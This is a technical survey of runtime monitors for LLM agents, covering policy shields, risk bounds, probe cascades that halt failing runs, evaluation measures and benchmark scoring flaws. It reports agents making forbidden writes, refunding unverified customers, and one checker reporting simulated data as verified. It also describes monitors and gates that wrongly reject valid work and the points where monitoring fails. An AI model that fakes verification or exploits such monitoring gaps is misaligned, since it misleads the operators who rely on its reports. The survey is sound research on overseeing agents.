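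The 3B model became more successful because a single refusal did not end its run. The software halted a run only after four refusals in a row. The model tended to give itself write access before asking for confirmation. When the shield blocked this call, the software prompted the model for another, and it often asked for the confirmation it had skipped. Retrying didn't help the 1.5B model, which always began with the same forbidden call at this setting and never completed the task.

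These results show that one shield can protect very different agents, at least in the environment Baheri and Wei designed, which has a few facts and six actions. In a real file system, the hard part would be choosing facts that satisfy the Markov assumption.

### What the logs reveal about the Markov assumption

This assumption can fail during a mail outage. Suppose the first notice after a refund fails with probability 10%, but a second attempt right after a failure fails with probability 80%, because the service is probably still down. A refund made as the third call then has an 8% risk of violating the policy. Pooling all attempts would give a failure rate of about 16% and a risk of 2.7%, which is within the 5% limit. The developer could correct this by adding a fact that records whether the last notice failed.

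Baheri and Wei test for such problems by checking whether the state before the current one helps predict the next. In the refund example, the test would compare notices sent right after a refund with notices sent right after a failed notice. With enough second attempts in the logs, it would find the difference.

They found no such dependence in any of the 160 combinations they could test in the grid or the 15 in the file system. To check that the test could detect a real problem, they removed the fact recording confirmation, and then found a dependence in four of seven combinations.

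Passing the test does not prove the assumption. The test covers only situations that appear often enough in the logs, and it can miss a dependence on something earlier in the run, such as how many times verification failed. Looking further back requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei included the previous action as well as the previous state, no combination in the grid had enough observations to test. If the test finds a problem and the developer adds a fact, the developer needs fresh logs for the new bound, because the proof does not cover facts chosen from the same data.

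If the assumption is slightly wrong, the theorem still holds, but with a higher bound. Let η be the largest total absolute difference between the next-state probabilities of two histories in the same state. Over T calls, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. The largest difference measured in the file system test was 0.08, which chance alone could easily produce. But if the true difference were 0.08, the bound could rise by 40 percentage points over an episode's ten calls, and the limit in that test was 5%. To keep the increase below one percentage point, the true difference would have to be under 0.002, which is far too small for this test to confirm.

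## Stopping runs that are predicted to fail their task

Suppose the refund agent's first lookup fails. It has broken no rule, and it can still pay the customer and send the notice if its other four calls all succeed, but this has seldom happened in past runs that started the same way. The operator might halt the run to save the cost of the remaining calls. The operator would be acting on a statistical forecast that the agent will fail its task, not that it will violate a policy.

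Halting a run on a predicted failure can end one that would have complied and succeeded, whereas halting on a bad prefix cannot. The operator usually saves only computation, so most methods limit the share of successful runs they may stop. The recall of successful runs is the share of would-be successes that a method allows to finish, so at 95% recall it wrongly halts five in every hundred of them. Liu's certificate check addresses the opposite mistake, in which an agent stops too early.

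### Signals of a failing run

The signals that take the least computation are by-products of running the agent. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities of the least likely tokens the model wrote, the length of each step, and the overlap between successive steps, which reveals loops. After a chosen step, a set of decision trees uses these measurements to make a single forecast of whether the run will fail. With a 30-billion-parameter model on a laptop, stopping runs this way reduced wasted energy by 15–20% and lost less than 5% of the successes.

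Other monitors read the text of the run. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the task description and the agent's last eight steps. The agents were trying to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. With a target of 5% false halts, the monitor saved 15–20% of all tokens across four agents. For the agent based on Qwen3.6 (27B), it saved 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for an adapted version of Pham and colleagues' method and 11.4% for a rule based only on run length. Since the last two figures are close, the signals used in Pham and colleagues' method may mostly have reflected that failing runs tend to be long.

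About a quarter of the runs that the monitor halted for this agent would have succeeded, even with a 5% limit on lost successes. The limit applies to the share of successful runs that are halted, not the share of halts that are mistaken. Because the agent solved two thirds of its tasks, there were many successful runs to halt by mistake.

An operator could also ask a leading model to judge the run, but the judge may cost more than it saves. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with their own monitor, a group of small models trained on the outcomes of past runs. The judges and the monitor read the agent's last three steps at step 5 and every third step after that. GPT-5.6 Luna's 425 coding runs cost $28.44 to complete. Judging them with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, and monitoring them with the small models cost $0.44.

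Let g be the share of execution cost that halting avoids, m the monitoring cost as a share of the full execution cost, and r the share of successes lost. Halting multiplies the cost per solved task by (1 − g + m) / (1 − r), so it lowers that cost only if g > m + r. Claude Opus 5 made the best forecasts in Liang and colleagues' study, but on one set of runs, halting based on its forecasts avoided 16% of the execution cost while monitoring added 45%.

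Agents can also judge whether they are likely to succeed. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding et al., 2025) tested two methods in simulated environments, telling agents that they could give up and having a separate module decide whether they should continue. Both methods saved steps and slightly lowered the success rate. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) asked models after each turn whether they could still finish within their budget. Halting when the answer was no saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But the models were too optimistic, and in failed runs they usually didn't recognize the failure until the last fifth of the run.

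A model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, might reveal a failure sooner. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its forecasts on them.

| Method | Signal | Access needed | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Token probabilities, length, repetition | Token probabilities | Once, after a chosen step |
| Wang and colleagues | Task description and last eight steps | Text only | Each step from about the 20th |
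| Liang and colleagues | Last three steps | Text only | Step 5, then every third step |
| Lin and colleagues | The agent's own estimate | Text only | After each turn |
| Ruan and colleagues | Hidden states | Model internals | Each of the first six rounds |

### The probe cascade

Ruan and colleagues place a gate after each of the first six rounds, where a round is one pass through the agent loop. A run has to get through every gate it reaches. They build this cascade from recorded runs with known outcomes:

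1. Train a linear probe for each round. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action, taken from one fixed layer of the model. The probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of failure. Each run gets its scores from probes trained on other tasks.
2. Choose a limit for each gate, meaning the share of successful runs that it must let through. Then find the lowest threshold on the failure score that meets this limit on a set of calibration runs.
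3. Try many combinations of limits on a separate set of validation runs. Keep those with which the share of successes surviving all six gates is at least two percentage points above the target, and choose the one that saves the most tokens.
4. If a formal guarantee is required, freeze the cascade and test it once on fresh successful runs.

The second step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the lowest survival rate consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level, here 95%. If a gate lets through 98 of 100 successful calibration runs, the bound is about 93.8%, so the gate would meet a limit of 90% but not one of 95%. If there are too few successful runs to support a limit, the gate halts nothing.

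The search covers six possible limits for each gate, from 85% to 100%, where 100% switches the gate off. This gives 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. With so many, some will do well on the validation runs by luck, so the search requires the extra two-point margin. In a separate test on one agent, Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the data. Recall on new runs missed the target in as many as 12 splits without the margin, depending on the target, and in at most four with it. An operator who builds only one cascade could therefore still get one that misses the target.

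### Why the gates need a joint limit

If two gates each let through 98% of successful runs, their combined recall can be anywhere from 96% to 98%, depending on how many of the same runs they halt. Out of 1,000 successful runs, each gate would halt 20. If both halt the same 20, 980 survive, but if they halt entirely different runs, only 960 do. With six such gates, the combined recall could be anywhere from 88% to 98%.

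Making every gate strict enough to cover the worst case loses most of the savings. When Ruan and colleagues required the same limit at all six gates, the cascade saved at most 8.3% of tokens at a 90% recall target and none at 95%. Simulating the whole cascade avoids this loss because it counts each successful run that would be halted only once, even if several gates would have halted it.

Liang and colleagues solve the same problem with a single threshold for all checks. For each successful calibration run, they take the highest failure score it received, because reaching the threshold once ends the run. They then set the threshold so that at most 5% of these maximum scores reach it. This is simpler than searching over gates, but the threshold can't be stricter in rounds where the forecast is poorer.

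### Savings on two short tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested three small models in two environments. In TextCraft, the agent has at most 20 rounds to craft an item by following recipes. In WebShop, it has at most ten rounds to find and buy a product that matches a request. They recorded 800 runs for each combination of model and environment. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random splits, with the savings from the best single gate in parentheses.

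| Environment | Agent | 90% recall target | 95% recall target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 60.2% (40.1%) | 45.0% (25.8%) |
| TextCraft | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 34.7% (22.0%) | 17.2% (10.7%) |
| TextCraft | Qwen3 (1.7B) | 47.3% (29.9%) | 26.8% (14.3%) |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 35.9% (19.2%) | 20.6% (8.0%) |
| WebShop | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 24.7% (2.8%) | 13.6% (1.1%) |
| WebShop | Qwen3 (1.7B) | 54.9% (8.3%) | 41.5% (3.8%) |

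The average recall was always within 2.4 percentage points of its target, but the savings varied widely between splits. For Qwen3 in WebShop at 95% recall, the standard deviation of the savings was 15.8 points. The savings also exclude any overhead from extracting hidden states while the agent runs, which Ruan and colleagues did not measure.

They then kept the cascade but replaced the hidden states with behavioral features (token probabilities, lengths and the number of earlier error messages). At 95% recall, the savings fell from 42.2% to 24.8% for Qwen2.5 in TextCraft and from 41.6% to 9.9% for Qwen3 in WebShop. Adding the behavioral features to the hidden states did not help. Timing largely explains the smaller savings. The behavioral forecasts were barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth, by which time over a third of the runs had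 ended. The comparison does not show that hidden states are better than text, because it did not include a monitor that reads the agent's steps, such as Wang and colleagues' or Liang and colleagues'.

### How many successes a guarantee needs

The final test on fresh runs gives a guarantee for the whole cascade, but the number of successful runs available limits how strong it can be. If the true recall is ρ, all n successful runs in the test survive with probability ρⁿ. When all of them do survive, the operator can rule out, at 95% confidence, every recall for which that probability is below 5%. The lowest recall that remains satisfies ρⁿ = 0.05, so:

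ρ = 0.05^(1/n)

A test on n successful runs can certify a recall of at most ρ = 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. The best possible result is that every run survives, so this limit applies even to a cascade that never halts a run. Certifying a recall of ρ therefore requires at least n = ln 0.05 / ln ρ successful runs, rounded up.

| Recall to certify | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
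| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |

These are minimums, because if the cascade halts one successful run in the test, certifying 98% recall takes 236 successes instead of 149. A cascade with a true recall of 99% has a 22% chance of passing a test on 149 successes without a false halt, so an operator should plan for a larger sample.

Weak agents also need many runs to produce enough successes. In a third environment, ALFWorld, where agents do simulated household tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in 106 of 477 runs. At that rate, 299 successes would take about 1,350 runs. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Successes on the same task are likely to resemble each other, so a gate that halts one may halt them all. The test should therefore use as many different tasks as possible.

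### Failing runs and hard tasks

A probe can forecast failure by recognizing a hard task, without detecting anything wrong with the run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two coding tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor ignores the run itself and gives it the failure rate of its task. Such forecasts are usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. This predictor's AUC is 0.9 over all 20 runs but exactly 0.5 within each task.

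To separate the two effects, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models that had attempted 500 coding tasks ten times each. Over the first ten turns, the average AUC within a task was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The data for the second model rule out an AUC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weak signal.

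This casts doubt on Ruan and colleagues' evidence that hidden states reveal a failing run. Training the probes on other tasks stops them from memorizing which tasks are hard, but not from recognizing hard tasks in general. They ran each task four or eight times but don't report the AUC among runs of the same task. Their WebShop results do suggest that the run itself matters, since the AUC for Qwen3 rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third while the task stayed the same. But some runs had finished by then, and the first search results may also have shown how hard the request was.

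Halting saves tokens in either case, but the explanation affects what an operator should do. If the task is the problem, identifying it before the run starts saves more tokens, and a retry will probably fail too. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a budget of two million tokens. The agent solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by estimated difficulty and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. In a similar test with the other model, adding a monitor that could halt runs after five turns did not increase the number solved. They estimate that halting would help only if the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

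Those thresholds apply to an operator who is free to skip tasks. A shop can't ignore customers with difficult requests, though it could pass them to a person at the start.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The savings in TextCraft and WebShop probably overstate what the cascade would save with a leading model. Stronger models fail less often, which leaves less computation to save, and their failures seem harder to predict. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that behavior-based monitors became less accurate as the agent became more capable. The within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models also differed in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. Most commercial providers don't give customers access to hidden states, so a company could use probes only on models it runs itself.

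Stopping failing runs early can save more computation on long tasks, but the first six rounds may be too early to predict the outcome. In coding runs by three Llama 3 models, the within-task AUC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Wang and colleagues' monitor waits about 20 steps before it can halt a run. A cascade for long tasks would need later gates, and each extra gate means searching six times as many combinations.

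Thresholds also transfer poorly between tasks. Liang and colleagues set theirs on one collection of coding runs, aiming for at most 5% false halts. The monitor halted 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, but 27.8% (40 of 144) on a benchmark of harder tasks. One likely reason is that successful runs there were longer and had more chances to cross the threshold. The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, so an operator who tracked only cost would have seen an improvement. Ruan and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness, and they advise updating the probes and thresholds with new labeled runs when the tasks change.

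### Restarting a halted run

Halting can save computation but can't by itself raise the number of successes, so some operators will want to use the saved computation for another attempt. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a condition under which intervening in runs improves the success rate. Let p be the share of the affected runs that would have failed, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it turns into failures. The intervention rescues a fraction pr of the affected runs and ruins a fraction (1 − p)d, so it helps only if p > d/(r + d).

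Wang and colleagues' restarts fit this condition closely. With a looser target of 25% false halts, 59% of the Qwen3.6 runs they halted would have failed (p = 59%). Restarting from scratch rescued 20% of those runs and ruined 27.5% of the runs that would have succeeded, so p had to exceed 58% for restarts to help. It was barely high enough, and the agent's success rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points. When the new run could inspect and reuse the old run's code edits, restarting rescued 29% and ruined 9%, so p only had to exceed 23%. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, but total token use rose by 44%.

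A refund agent can't take back a payment the way a coding agent can discard its earlier edits, so if it restarted without the old trace, it might pay the customer twice. The software would have to carry over both the record of past calls and the state of the policy monitor.

### Combining the forecast with a policy monitor

A forecast that a run will fail its task doesn't show whether the agent still has duties under the policy, so the software should act on the forecast only when the policy monitor finds that stopping now would comply. In the "notice owed" state, it should let the agent send the notice before stopping the run. A forecast is most useful before the refund, when stopping is still safe.

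If the policy requires the refund, the policy monitor can detect some task failures as bad prefixes, and the enforcer can halt those runs without a forecast. If a run counts as successful only when it also complies with the policy, these halts never stop a run that would have succeeded, so they don't reduce recall. The forecast is then needed only for runs that could still succeed.

The operator should collect the calibration and test runs with the policy monitor switched on, because the monitor's refusals change the agent's later behavior and therefore the signals used to forecast failure.

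*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) connects the two kinds of monitor more directly. It converts traces into sequences of standard events and trains a neural network on these to warn of failure. It also builds small automata from the same events, which keep about 91% of the network's score on a standard measure of warning quality. A developer can check these automata against the task's requirements, but cannot do this with a probe's weighted sum. However, the automata describe how past runs went, not which continuations remain possible, so a prefix that reaches a state that usually precedes failure is not necessarily bad. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured how well the warnings work on new tasks or agents.

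## Measuring whether halting works

An enforcer can usually prevent all violations by halting every run before its first call, so a low violation rate is not very informative unless the evaluator also reports how much work the agent completed.

Suppose 100 customers, each owed a refund, contact the shop, and the refund agent works under its original two rules. Without an enforcer, the agent pays and complies in 60 runs. In 15 runs it complies but never pays, in 20 it pays before verifying the customer, and in 5 it pays a verified customer but ends the run without sending a notice. The table compares this baseline with three enforcers. For the last row, assume that after half of the refusals the agent verifies the customer, pays and sends the notice, and that after the other half it stops.

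| Enforcer | Violating runs | Halted runs | False halts | Refunds completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Halts every run before its first call | 0 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Halts when the agent proposes an unverified refund | 5 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Refuses the unverified refund and lets the run continue | 5 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

An enforcer that halts every run prevents all violations, but the agent completes no refunds. Tests by He and colleagues on 43 long Toolathlon tasks showed a similar pattern. Without a guard, GPT-5.4 mini avoided violations in 18 runs and completed one task within the rules. With AgentSpec, it avoided violations in 40 runs but completed no tasks within the rules.

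### What each measure hides

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Share of runs that break the policy | Whether the agent accomplished anything |
| Missed violations | Share of violating runs in which the enforcer did not act in time | Violations that the formula does not cover |
| False halts | Share of would-be compliant or successful runs that the enforcer halts | How many of the halts were mistakes |
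| Earliness | Number of calls between the verdict and the violation or the end of the run | Whether an irreversible call had already happened |
| Work saved | Share of calls, tokens or cost that halting avoids | Lost successes and the cost of monitoring |
| Task success | Share of runs that reach the user's goal | Violations on the way to the goal |
| Repeated-run success | Share of tasks on which every one of several runs succeeds | Tasks that the agent completes only sometimes |
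| Added latency | Extra time per call or per task | Extra calls that follow a refusal, if measured per call |

The delay of a logical verdict can be measured from the first call after which no compliant continuation is left. If the shop requires the refund and the agent is still unverified after three of its five calls, a violation is unavoidable, so an enforcer that reports it after the fifth call is two calls late. A forecast of task failure has no such reference point, so evaluators usually count the calls or tokens between the alarm and the end of the run. An enforcer that halts too readily does well on this measure, so the measure is only useful for comparing enforcers with the same rate of false halts.

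If c of n runs on a task succeed, the estimated chance that k runs all succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimated chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With four successes in five runs and k = 2, these estimates are 60% and 100%.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. On the 43 tasks in Sneaky Sasquatch, one of Anand and colleagues' domains, MENTOR's prompt shield raised the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five runs from 49% to 63%, but lowered the share it completed at least once from 95% to 86%. With so few tasks, both changes could be due to chance. Still, reporting only one score would give a misleading picture of the agent.

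Latency per call can also understate how much time a shield adds to a task. For Llama 3.1 on company-operations tasks, the prompt shield raised the average time per call from 0.59 to 0.73 seconds. But the agent proposed 8.7 calls per task instead of 4.8, so the time per task rose from about 2.8 to 6.4 seconds. Some of the extra calls were probably steps that the unshielded agent had wrongly skipped.

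### The missing counterfactual

An operator's logs show how many runs the enforcer halted, but not how many of those runs would have complied or succeeded. To estimate false halts, an evaluator needs runs that continue past the point where the enforcer would have stopped them.

In a shadow run, the enforcer records the call at which it would have halted the agent but lets the agent continue. With halting switched on, the trace would have been the same up to that call and ended there, so one shadow run gives the outcomes both with and without halting. Any violation the enforcer would have prevented still happens, so shadow runs belong in a simulator or in settings where a violation can only waste computation.

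An enforcer that refuses calls is harder to evaluate because, as Ray showed, runs without refusals can't reveal how the agent would respond to one. The evaluator therefore needs separate runs with the enforcer switched on.

Replay applies an enforcer to existing recordings of agent runs. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) uses it to score runs for training. The score is u − λv, where u is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 otherwise, v is the number of executed calls the enforcer would have refused, and λ is the penalty for each such call. The replay gives the enforcer only the facts available at the time of each call, because later facts would make its decisions look better than they could have been during the run. After a call that the enforcer would have refused, replay has the same limitation as a shadow run.

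Zhang and colleagues checked for wrongful refusals by replaying 49 data-changing calls through their enforcer. The calls came from the reference solutions for airline tasks in tau2-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated customers. The enforcer refused none. In a live run, however, it refused a flight change that appeared in the reference solution. The reference upgraded the basic-economy ticket before changing the flight, but the agent tried to change the flight first, which the policy forbids. An evaluator who ignored the order of the calls would have counted this refusal as a mistake.

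With matched repetitions, the evaluator runs each task several times with the enforcer and several times without it, then compares the two groups of runs. This works for refusals as well as halts, but many agents are so inconsistent that the evaluator learns little about any one task from a few repetitions. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), three models attempted each of 200 tau2-bench tasks 50 times. GPT-5 mini succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 123 of the tasks, and the other two models did so for 111 and 94.

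Repeating a task without halting estimates the agent's chance of success from the start of the task. If the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 unhalted runs, a halted run had about a 90% chance of success when it started, but that chance may have been much lower by the time of the halt. If the simulator can save its state, the evaluator can instead let several unhalted copies continue from the halting point and count how many succeed.

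An evaluator needs none of this to check a verdict that a prefix is bad, because the policy is enough. For example, the refund agent may still be unverified with two calls left, in a shop that requires the refund. Each call uses one of four tools and either succeeds or fails, which gives eight possibilities per call. The run can continue in 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 ways, including stopping immediately, and a short program can confirm that none of them complies. For longer budgets, a second monitor that uses a different algorithm can check the verdict.

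Such a check does not cover errors in the formula or the labels. Forecasts and risk estimates, by contrast, always need data. A recall certificate requires successful runs that were allowed to finish, and Baheri and Wei's risk bound requires logged tool results.

### Errors in benchmark scoring

Even when a run finishes, the benchmark may score it incorrectly. Anand and colleagues found this problem in SOP-Bench, which tests agents on company procedures. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up facts such as the patient's insurance status and passes them to a registration tool. The simulated tool ignores these inputs and returns the stored correct answer for that patient. The scorer checks only the tools' outputs, so an agent can submit false information and still pass.

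Among the runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the registration inputs did not match the lookup results in 68% of Qwen3's runs and 48% of Llama 3.1's. MENTOR's prompt shield eliminated such runs because one of its rules blocks mismatched registrations. The benchmark's score therefore understates what the shield achieved, so Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

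Tau2-bench checks the final database and what the agent told the customer, but not the procedure in between. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that received full marks from the benchmark but 85 out of 100 from AgentPex, a program that checks procedures. One fault was that the agent did not look up the reservation again after canceling it. AgentPex took that step from a plan it had predicted, so it is debatable whether the airline's policy required it.

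Results from He and colleagues suggest that the problem is more than an isolated case. Without a guard, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29 of 50 airline tasks but broke at least one of their formal rules in 14 of those 29 runs.

An evaluator who treats benchmark failures as policy violations can also count compliant runs as violations. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) reports a run that the original tau-bench marked as faulty because the agent had called a nonexistent tool named "think", although the agent had followed all the airline's rules.

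Labels that researchers add to a benchmark can be wrong too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used a program to label violations in tau-bench traces. The program matched each call to its result by identifier, but most of the traces reuse identifiers, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. The researchers found the mistake when they wrote a second, independent version of the program and compared the two.

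### Evaluators that disagree

A company that deploys an agent has no reference answers, so it often asks a language model to judge the transcripts. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether such a judge can replace a benchmark's own scoring. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini made 2,160 runs on 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench, and four evaluators scored every run:

- Native scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the reference answer.
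- A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript and decides whether the run passes.
- A second judge is the same model with the company's policy added to its prompt.
- The boundary check asks whether the task called for a write (a call that changes the database) and whether one occurred. It passes the run if the two answers match.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed. Consistent verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

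To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labeled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In 11 runs the agent had made a forbidden write, such as canceling a reservation the policy did not allow it to cancel. Another 55 runs were entirely correct. The table includes a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. All the judges in the table read full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
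|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 0 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 0 | 9 |

Adding the policy barely changed the weaker judge's verdicts but made the stronger one reject most of the good runs. In a live enforcer, a judge that strict would cause many false halts.

The boundary check caught all 11 runs with forbidden writes, but those runs were defined by what it detects, a write when the task expected none. The annotators found 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. The boundary check caught 24 of them, compared with 40 for native scoring and 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy. Most of the runs the boundary check missed contained an expected write with the wrong content or at the wrong time. To use the check, a company also has to specify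 in advance which requests should lead to a write.

None of the four evaluators was good at judging policy compliance. Their estimated agreement with the human labels was between 60% and 67%, while a rule that called every run compliant would have scored 69%. The annotators agreed with each other on only 74% of runs, even after a meeting to align their criteria. They had agreed to call a run compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made missteps and corrected them, so the labels are a poor guide to whether an agent followed rules about the order of its calls.

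### Gates that rejected valid requests

Im also tested gates, enforcers that check a write before it executes. A language model compared each proposed write with the policy. In the strictest setting, the agent could revise a rejected write twice before the software blocked it and ended the run.

Without gates, the agent made a forbidden write in 60 of 540 runs, almost all of them on airline tasks. The strictest setting did not significantly reduce this number. On retail tasks with GPT-4.1, the gates may have done harm. In 17 matched pairs, the run without gates passed the boundary check and the run with gates failed it, while the reverse happened in 4 pairs. This difference was not significant after Im corrected for the number of tests.

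Two traces suggest a cause. The model that checked the writes received a record of the conversation that cut off each message after 800 characters. In one retail run, the status of the customer's order began at character 950 of a tool result, so the model did not receive it. The model repeatedly rejected a valid change to the order, and the software ended the run. In the other run, the record omitted the messages in which the customer had confirmed their identity. Im did not measure how many failures came from this defect, but more than half of the retail tool results exceeded the limit, compared with about a quarter of the airline ones.

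### Simple gates that raised task success

Gates can work well when they have reliable information. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) reports an experiment on the same airline domain with gates that used no language model. Each gate was a short program that read the current database before allowing a write. The airline's tools would carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbade. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

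The four gates in the main set blocked ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent had not yet read. When a gate blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could continue.

Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on all 50 airline tasks, five times each. Successful runs rose from 74 to 105 of 250 (29.6% to 42.0%). A second experiment with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 231 to 323 of 750. In the first experiment, the estimated chance of succeeding in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%.

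The benchmark scores a run by replaying the agent's recorded calls in a fresh environment. Reddy and colleagues changed the scoring to remove refused calls before the replay, because those calls could have executed during it and made a good run look wrong.

The gain came mostly from tasks on which a gate refused something. On those 26 tasks, successes rose from 18 to 43 of 130 runs. On the other 24, they rose from 56 to 62 of 120, which could be due to chance.

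Reddy and colleagues then compared each refused write with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the refusal as correct if that solution didn't include the write. They also removed one gate at a time from a set of five, which included an extra gate for basic-economy tickets.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Change in success rate when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | −2 |
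| Read before write | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

They conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. It made the most refusals, all of them correct by this standard, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. But the drop was only 2 points, far less than the overall gain of 12.4 points, and they give no margin of error for the removal test. The evidence for this gate's accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for its share of the gain. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals, which the overall success rate would not have shown.

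The cancellation gate was particularly useful against deception. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, but in at most one of 16 runs in any setup without them. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs.

The result depends on the tools and the choice of tasks. In the retail domain, where many tools already reject forbidden requests, a set of gates reduced successes from 40 to 37 of 64. On eight airline tasks where the mistakes that the gates target are common, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4.

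GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same four gates, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. They also tested the gates on the same 50 tasks they had used to write them, and did not check whether a more forceful prompt would have helped as much. Some of the improvement may have come from the explanations given with the refusals.

### Evidence that agents ignored

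In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for missed chances to intervene in 95 failed runs. The runs came from systems in which several language-model agents worked together, mostly to answer questions or write programs. Claude read the full trace of each run and recorded where the error began, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and which kinds of control could have caught it.

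In 68 of the runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41 runs they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of those 19, an agent assigned to check the work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In the question-answering runs, the error typically began 18% of the way through, so a monitor that used such evidence early could have avoided much of the work.

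Claude judged that a rule for ending stalled runs could have caught 38 of the 95 failures, and that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 70. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with either control to measure its effect. Claude also knew that every run had failed, which makes warning signs easier to find. The sample contains no successful runs, so it is unclear how many of them would include similar contradictions. A judge that halted on every contradiction might cause many false halts.

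A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, and the agents responded in 34, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error. Agents that made a new plan typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so a monitor that only tells an agent to reconsider may achieve little.

Wang and colleagues also found that in 26 of 58 runs by one of the systems, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of those 25 failures. A monitor trained on such labels could learn to attribute failures to an agent's behavior when the content filter caused them.
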